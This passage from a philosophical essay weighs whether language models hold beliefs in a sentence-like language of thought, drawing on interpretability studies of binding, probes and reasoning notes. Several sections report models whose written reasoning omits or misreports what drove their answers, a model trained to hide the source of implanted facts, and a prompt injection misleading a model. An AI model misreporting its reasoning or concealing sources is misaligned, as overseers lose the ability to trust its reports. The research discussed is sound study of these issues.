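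A complete log may be impossible because a system may have endlessly many tacit beliefs, as Cynthia seems to have about her beer. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments, or only the most important attitudes.

The idea goes back to 1974, when David Lewis asked how someone who had all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson had set a similar puzzle but gave the interpreter only the person's behaviour. Lewis admitted that nobody would ever have all the physical facts about Karl. Researchers can come close to having all the computational facts about a language model, so Chalmers thinks the puzzle has become a practical task for AI.

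Existing methods fall well short of solving it. Probes depend on labelled examples and are better suited to beliefs than to goals. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, can list features that nobody chose beforehand. Researchers applied one with 34 million features to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. The features mostly correspond to concepts, and researchers still have to find out how the model binds them into propositions. The working notes that many models write are already in sentences, but they can leave out or misreport what led to an answer. Chalmers expects the programme to take decades.

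As with his quasi-beliefs, Chalmers avoids disputes about machine minds by having the log record "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat has these, because it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. He also says that the programme doesn't depend on a language of thought. It is therefore useful to people who disagree about belief, but a good log wouldn't settle their disagreement. An entry could accurately summarize what the whole system was doing even if no single inner state corresponded to it, like the remark that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early.

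### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside can do as much as Chalmers hopes. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything she does on that basis, without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude acceptance, and Friedman and Duede use it to argue roughly as follows:

1. Researchers conclude that an internal state is a belief if it has certain features, such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.
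2. A state of acceptance could have those features too.
3. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.
4. To tell them apart, we have to see how the system behaves when the evidence, the stakes and the setting change.
5. A probe trained on a fixed list of sentences doesn't show this.
6. So such a probe can't show that a state is a belief.

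Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone would discover that birds fly by studying only an ostrich feather. Researchers have to see what the whole animal does before they can ask what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the instructions, type of prompt, available tools and earlier conversation.

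The experiments on implanted facts support them, because hostile questions revealed a difference between prompted and trained models that the standard probe did not detect. The prompted models behaved as we would expect if they merely accepted the claim.

The argument is much weaker against internal evidence in general. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use already requires researchers to change a state and watch what the model does, and researchers can also run a probe in many different situations. For example, they could give a model the same evidence about a drug's safe dose twice, saying once that a mistake would be harmless and once that it would be fatal. If both the model's answer and the probe's reading shifted with the stakes, the state would look more like acceptance than belief. If only the answer shifted, the model might just be more cautious about saying what it believed.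 Telling these cases apart requires both the probe and the answers. Friedman and Duede don't reject such work, though they think behaviour should come first.

Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for not mentioning its prompt, and its answers would look the same whether it had come to believe the facts or had only learned to hide their source. A psychofunctionalist should expect to need both internal and behavioural evidence, because she holds that a belief is an internal state and that only its effects across many situations show whether it has the right role. Schwitzgebel needs internal evidence only as a clue to what the model would do in untested situations.

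## Whether language models have a language of thought

A model could rely on an internal state as a believer relies on a belief, but on the language-of-thought account, that state would be a belief only if it were also sentence-like. The six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list give researchers something specific to look for inside a network.

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network used in current language models. Their components called attention heads copy information from one token's activations to another's. Researchers can overwrite activations to test whether a supposed part of a representation behaves like a part.

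### Discrete constituents

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on toy computer programs. Each program had 16 lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", and a final line that asked for the value of one variable. To find the value of w, the model has to go from w to j to k to 2 and ignore chains that lead elsewhere. After training on 450,000 programs, it answered more than 99.9 per cent of new ones correctly.

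The researchers then looked for separate parts in the activations and found one small group of components that carried the number on a line and another that carried the variable's name. When they replaced each group's values with those from a different program, this had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time for numbers and 87 per cent for names. The model can therefore change one part and keep the other.

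Early in training, the model also learned a shortcut, which was to answer with the number on the first line. This got 56 per cent of programs right. The finished model still used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and followed the chain of variables otherwise. So a network can have a systematic method without using it every time it gives a systematic answer.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found separable features in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is", some features represented smallness, others the idea of an opposite, and others the language of the sentence. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot". Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" made it give a synonym of "small". The researchers said their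 method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so examples this clear may not be typical.

### Role-filler independence

In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could distinguish strings of syllables with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", from strings with the pattern ABB, even when all the syllables were new. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama3-70B a similar task. A prompt might contain "pen moss pen", "tar lid tar" and "cup fig", and the model had to supply "cup". The words were random, so the model could not rely on familiar associations between them. It was right 95 per cent of the time.

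Yang and colleagues describe three stages of processing:

1. Attention heads in early layers mark each word as an A or a B, according to which other word in its group it matches.
2. Heads in the middle layers work out whether an A or a B should come next.
3. Heads in later layers find the word that has that role in the unfinished group.

To test the first two stages, the researchers compared "pen moss pen" with "moss pen pen". Both end in "pen", but "pen" is the A in the first and the B in the second. Moving activations from one prompt to the other pushed the model toward the answer that fitted the pattern of the prompt they came from. When the researchers switched off the heads that mattered most at each stage, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the less relevant heads to get the same result.

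The roles were not completely independent of the words that filled them, because the heads' output still carried some trace of each word. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on its subject matter. Lupyan's experiment on typical and unusual agents found a similar weakness in people, so if imperfect independence ruled out a language of thought in models, it might rule one out in people too.

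Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what makes a network develop such roles. They trained small networks on the same two patterns and tested them by swapping roles without changing any words. They recorded the average activation *a* for the last word of an example when it was an A, and the average *b* when it was a B. Then, for a new word with activation *z*, they replaced *z* with

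*z* − *a* + *b*

If the network represents the role separately from the word, it should now answer as though the word were a B. The flip rate, as Li and Webb call it, is the proportion of cases in which this happens.

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 100 different words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 different words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more different words, 2 patterns | near 100% |

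In another experiment, some words always had the same role during training. A network could then succeed by learning that "pen" is always an A, without learning roles. As the share of such words rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero, but the networks still did almost perfectly on ordinary tests. Networks trained on only 100 words, all with fixed roles, failed when the researchers reversed the roles, while networks with a much larger vocabulary passed. Good answers to familiar questions are therefore weak evidence of a model's format. The results also show that a difference in format can affect behaviour only in unusual circumstances.

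A simple network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, so the variety of the training data seems to matter more than the design of the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn had complained that a network could learn one thought and not its rearrangement. In these experiments, their complaint fit networks trained on narrow data much better than those trained on varied data. Li and Webb's networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found. The networks developed the heads that mark words as A or B, but chose the answer by a different method.

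### Combining by vectors

A vector is a list of numbers, and the simplest way to combine two vectors is to add them. But the sum doesn't record who plays which role. If John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both become (1, 1). Smolensky solved this by multiplying the vector for each filler, such as John, by a vector for its role, such as the lover, before adding.

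Let the agent role, the one who loves, be (1, 0), and the patient role, the one who is loved, be (0, 1). To multiply a role by a filler, take each number in the role and multiply the whole filler by it, which gives a grid with one row for each number in the role. For "John loves Mary":

- agent × John = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]
- patient × Mary = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]
- sum = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

For "Mary loves John", the same steps give [[0, 1], [1, 0]], so the two thoughts now have different vectors. The network can also compute who has which role. It can get the agent in "Mary loves John" by multiplying each row of the grid by the matching number in the agent vector and adding the results: 1 × (0, 1) + 0 × (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is the vector for Mary.

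Quilty-Dunn and colleagues deny that this is real role-filler independence. They say that such products can simulate the way sentences combine, but that the original elements do not keep their identity in the result. This is hard to see in the example, because each row of the grid is John or Mary. But if the agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role is (−0.8, 0.6), "John loves Mary" becomes [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], and neither row is John or Mary. Multiplying by the agent role still gives (1, 0), the vector for John, so the network can recover John from the grid. But John isn't a piece of the grid the way the word "John" is a piece of the sentence.

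Recovery can also be imperfect. Suppose the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0.6, 0.8), so the two roles overlap. Recovering the agent of "John loves Mary" then gives (1, 0.6), which is John with some of Mary mixed in. A different multiplier would correct this, but no multiplier can always correct it if the network needs more roles than each role vector has numbers. What the network recovers for John then depends partly on who else is in the thought, which is a real failure of independence.

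The best reply is that a part keeps its identity if the system can treat it as the same part wherever it occurs. If the roles are well separated, the network recovers exactly the same vector for John whether he loves or is loved, and whoever the other person is. Any later process that responds to that vector will treat him the same way in both thoughts. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues could answer that the recovered vector is the real mental word and the grid is only a way of storing it, like a compressed file. But they would then be conceding that a system could store its beliefs in grids and still think in something like sentences.

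Language models seem able to keep track of who has which attribute without products of this kind. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that models instead add a kind of tag, called a binding ID, to their activations. When a model reads that Alice is friendly and Bob is tall, it adds one tag to the activations for "Alice" and "friendly" and another to those for "Bob" and "tall". When asked about Bob, it retrieves the attribute with Bob's tag. Li and Webb found that small networks also developed such tags, again mainly when the data were varied. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, swapping the tags changed the answer in just 23 per cent of cases.

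The objection to products is weaker against tags. A transformer has a separate activation vector for each token, so "Alice" and "friendly" have different vectors, and adding a tag to the vector for "Alice" leaves the rest of it unchanged. Tags also work for people and attributes that did not appear together in training.

### Facts learned in one direction

All these experiments concern things a model has just read. Role-filler independence looks much weaker in facts stored in a model's weights. GPT-4 could often name Tom Cruise's mother but not say whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer was. If the model had stored a sentence such as PFEIFFER IS THE MOTHER OF CRUISE, in which each person's symbol stays the same in any position, it should have been able to answer both questions.

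In 2025 Boshi Wang and Huan Sun proposed that this is a binding problem. A network may represent a person differently when it reads her name than when it has to produce her name as an answer. What it learns about her in one case would then help little in the other, which would be a clear failure of role-filler independence.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and developers can reduce the problem by training on text that states facts in both directions. A model that can write notes may also list candidate answers and check each one. Both methods work around the failure, so the improved answers don't show that newer models store facts in a form that has no direction. Models can use a fact in either direction when it is in the prompt, so they may have sentence-like representations of what they are currently reading while most of the long-term knowledge in their weights is in another format.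 That would be awkward for the language-of-thought account, because the weights are the natural place for standing beliefs.

### Predicates and logical operators

A tag that links "Alice" to "friendly" is close to a predicate applied to an argument. In 2024 Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used tags of this kind to read whole propositions from a model's activations, such as "Greg lives in Italy". Probes identified the people and attributes, and a second method used the tags to match each attribute to a person. Their approach was developed on simple sentences but also worked on short stories and Spanish text. When something such as a malicious instruction in the prompt misled the model into a wrong answer, the propositions read from its activations sometimes still matched the text.

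This is good evidence that models represent more than a list of words, but it covers only a few kinds of fact, such as where people live and what their jobs are. A table with a row for each person could hold the same information. Tags also don't distinguish "the tall man is friendly" from "the friendly man is tall", because the same three words get the same tag in both. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat a similar distinction as a sign of real predicates in human vision, so the evidence about models doesn't meet their standard.

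The evidence for logical operators is weaker. Guan Zhe Hong and colleagues studied how several language models, including Mistral 7B, solve small puzzles with rules such as "A or B implies C". They found separate groups of attention heads that located the relevant rule, carried it to the end of the prompt, looked up the facts and chose the answer. The models therefore divide the task into steps, but a model could do this without a symbol that means OR and makes the same contribution whenever it occurs.

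Research on truth probes found a direction in activations that reverses when a statement contains a negation. This shows that models track negation, but a NOT operator must also be the same for every sentence it applies to, and inferences must depend on it. A stronger test, following Li and Webb's method, would measure the average difference between "or" and "and" in rules about one subject, apply it to rules about other subjects, and check whether the model's conclusions change as logic requires. Until a test like this succeeds, logical operators are the most distinctive feature of sentences but the one with the least support inside models, as was also true of object files.

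### Inferential promiscuity

Lindsey and colleagues traced a simple inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before answering "Austin", the model activated features for Texas, which the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the fact that Dallas is in Texas as a premise and combined it with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, without writing out the intermediate step.

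Language models can't always combine facts they learned separately. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, models that learned two invented facts from separate documents couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate step. Ryan Greenblatt reported in January 2026 that recent models had become much better at combining two or three everyday facts without writing out the steps. But those facts occur in many documents, so his result doesn't show that models can now combine facts that each appeared in only one context.

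Inferential promiscuity requires that many processes be able to use the same representation, so successfully chaining two facts is not enough. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, gives the most direct evidence so far. It starts from a neuroscientific theory that the brain contains many specialized processes and a small shared workspace whose contents are available to all of them. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, people can describe a mental image or a plan and reason with it, but they can't do this with the processes that control their posture or breathing.

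The researchers looked for something similar with the Jacobian lens, the tool that Sutradhar and Roger used to look for signs of private disbelief. For each layer ℓ, it computes

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

where *h*_ℓ is the activation for a token at that layer and *h*_final is the activation in the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. Averaging over a thousand varied texts removes the effects that depend on one particular text. Applied to an activation, the result is a ranking of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, whether or not it says them this time.

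When the researchers suppressed the part of the activations corresponding to these words, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it had trouble with more complicated internal reasoning. The vectors for these words also connect more widely than other vectors do with the model's weights, in both earlier and later layers. We would expect this of a format that many processes can read and write.

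In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and removing the newly trained representations largely undid the improvement. So the representations the model uses to report its principles also seem to guide its behaviour when nobody asks it to reflect.

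The lens's output is less like a sentence than this might suggest. The researchers describe it as a "small, evolving set of unspoken words". The words are discrete constituents and can be useful in many inferences, but a set has no grammar to combine them into a proposition. The missing structure might be elsewhere in the activations, since the lens finds only concepts that a single token expresses, and the researchers think it captures the workspace only approximately.

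Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also require a representation to be available for inference automatically, and they rely on evidence from inferences that people make without noticing. But the model still made many of its automatic inferences when the researchers suppressed the shared format, so those inferences must use something else. A model might have promiscuous representations for deliberate reasoning and more specialized ones for the rest.

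### Abstract content

A model trained on text has little sensory detail to leave out, so the test for abstract content is whether its representations are independent of particular words. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares features between English, French and Chinese, which is good evidence that many of its representations are independent in this way. As further evidence, Lindsey and colleagues found that the same replacement for "small" worked in all three languages.

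The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research that compared successive generations of models. In newer models, more of the neurons that respond to language were shared between languages. Switching off the shared neurons did disproportionately more damage than switching off neurons specific to one language. This suggests that the shared neurons do some of the model's general reasoning and don't only translate between languages.

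The Jacobian lens reveals even more abstract content. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it showed words for a bug in code the model was reading and for the biological function of a protein given only as a raw sequence. In the last few layers, it instead showed the word the model was about to write. The evidence is strongest for abstract content, but of all the properties this one gives the least support for sentence-like structure, because a single unit in a network can represent something abstract.

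### Breakdowns on new combinations

If a model has reusable parts, it should be able to combine them in ways that it has never seen. This is hard to test in a large language model, because its training text contains almost every kind of sentence. Researchers therefore train smaller transformers on artificial data and leave some combinations out. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the results depend on what is new:

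- In tests of lexical generalization, a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar place. For example, the network has seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and must now handle it as the object. Standard transformers are almost perfect at this.
- In tests of structural generalization, the structure of the sentence is new. For example, the network has seen "the cake on the plate" and must now handle "the cake on the plate on the table by the door". In 2022 Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller found that standard transformers failed almost completely.

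The second result may be weaker evidence against a mental grammar than it seems. A rule that can apply to its own results should work at any depth, but later research suggests that the networks failed partly because they had learned accidental patterns in the training data, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence. When researchers removed these patterns without changing what the sentences meant, the networks did significantly better.

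In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, each with its own rules, so that it could work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It did as well as people and made some of the same mistakes. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions of an instruction than its training had included. This is a serious failure, because people who understand how to repeat an action three times can usually repeat it five times. But this was one small network, and its failure doesn't show what models trained on far more varied data can do.

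Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with a hidden structure, but that it is still disputed whether this amounts to a language of thought. Yang and colleagues think their results partly vindicate both sides of the older debate. Their model developed something like symbol processing to solve an abstract problem, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected, but nobody had to build it in. Their interpretation seems fair for the very simple problem they studied.

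### Written reasoning and memory files

A defender of the language-of-thought account might do better to look for sentences in the text that models write for their own use. Many models write working notes before they answer, and agents often save files that they read again days later. These notes and files consist of actual sentences, with separate words, grammatical roles, predicates and logical operators, and the model can use them as premises.

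Even if the sentences a model writes while reasoning belonged to a language of thought, they wouldn't all be beliefs. A model that writes "suppose the answer is 12" may be about to show that the answer isn't 12. "The answer is 12" has the right format for a belief, but only the model's later use of it could show whether the model believes it or is just trying it out.

The main question is whether the sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. The reasoning usually gave other grounds for the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and how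 it explained the sum. The model estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another, but when asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one.

If a model answers better after writing out intermediate steps, that doesn't prove it is using the content of those steps. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to write rows of dots before answering. On some problems the dots helped as written steps would have, because each extra token let the network do more computation.

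A more direct test is to alter the notes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether its answer changed. The answer nearly always followed the altered reasoning on some tasks and hardly ever did on others. Difficulty seems to explain part of this variation. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without notes, the notes have to contain much of the real reasoning. On easy questions, the model can work out the answer internally, and the notes may be little more than a justification.

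So written sentences can be working parts of a model's reasoning, at least on hard problems. Even then, a second objection is that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues want a format that doesn't depend on a natural language such as English. A network has to process an English sentence before it can use it, just as a person has to read a note before acting on it. If the resulting activations carry out the inference, the sentence is an aid to thought, and we can't infer the format of the thought from the sentence's grammar.

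This objection is strong for people, who can think without writing, but it applies less clearly to a model that can't solve the problem unless it writes. Each step of the model's reasoning depends on the text of earlier steps, and nothing else carries the whole chain, so its notes do more than record a conclusion it has already reached. But models don't need words to reason in steps. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a model to feed its own activations back in as input in place of written words, and it did better than models that reasoned in writing on some problems that required searching through many possibilities. If such models become common, developers will have removed the most sentence-like part of machine reasoning without making the models worse at reasoning.

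Memory files are closer to standing beliefs, because an agent keeps them and relies on them later. In 1998 Andy Clark and Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. They pointed out that he always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts it automatically, and that he wrote the address down because he had accepted it as true.

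An agent's memory file can meet these conditions, and it satisfies Fodor's formula more literally than anything researchers have found in a network's weights. It contains a stored sentence that means that P, which the agent reads and acts on. But some agents consult their files only occasionally, and a file may include text that the agent copied from a web page without accepting it. Anyone who rejects the argument about Otto will also say that the file is part of the agent's surroundings. Even if the file does count, it accounts for few of the agent's apparent beliefs, because it usually won't include commonplace facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

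### Denying belief or dropping the format

Suppose a system acts in every way like a believer, and its internal states respond to evidence, combine in inference and guide action, but are not sentence-like. A defender of the language-of-thought account then has to either deny that the system has beliefs or give up the requirement that beliefs be sentence-like.

The best argument for denying that a system without sentence-like states has beliefs is that the format of its states will sooner or later affect its behavior. Li and Webb's networks with fixed roles gave nearly perfect answers on ordinary tests, but those with a small vocabulary failed when the roles changed. Anyone who had said from the start that these networks hadn't learned the rule would have been right. On this view, a system without sentence-like states seems to act just like a believer only because nobody has yet found the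 circumstances in which it fails.

But this argument implies that the imagined system can't exist, and doesn't explain why it would lack beliefs if it did. If researchers had looked hard for such circumstances and found none, still insisting on a sentence-like format would be the kind of chauvinism Block complained about. Insisting on that format also causes trouble for human beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that people have mental maps as well as mental sentences. Suppose someone finds her way to the church using a mental map that shows it north of the school. If only sentence-like states can be beliefs, the state that guides her isn't a belief, even though she will say that the church is north of the school and act on it.

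Dropping the requirement leaves computationalist representationalist functionalism without its claim about sentences. A belief would still be an internal representation in the right causal role, so the account would still be deep and would exclude a system that had the dispositions but no suitable representations. Such a view could use Yetman's account of representation, which allows representations to take different forms in different kinds of system and has no conditions about parts or grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues' F-belief similarly requires an internal state with a meaning and a role but no particular format.

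The drawback is that systematicity would no longer follow from what belief is. It would be a fact about how some believers store their beliefs, and would need a separate explanation in each kind of mind. A defender could reduce this problem by requiring only as much structure as belief needs to play its role. To infer from any suitable pair of premises that a particular animal is striped, a system has to treat the same animal and the same property alike in different thoughts, whether or not it uses separate physical symbols for them. This requirement would keep something close to role-filler independence and let the other properties vary. On this version, a model might believe what it has just read more fully than it believes a fact it can recall in only one direction.

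Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could easily accept this, because the sentence-like format was only a working assumption in their theory of belief. Fodor would have to give up more, because he used the forms of mental sentences to explain how a physical process could preserve the logical relations between thoughts. If a process can do this with states that lack such forms, he would need a different explanation for that process.
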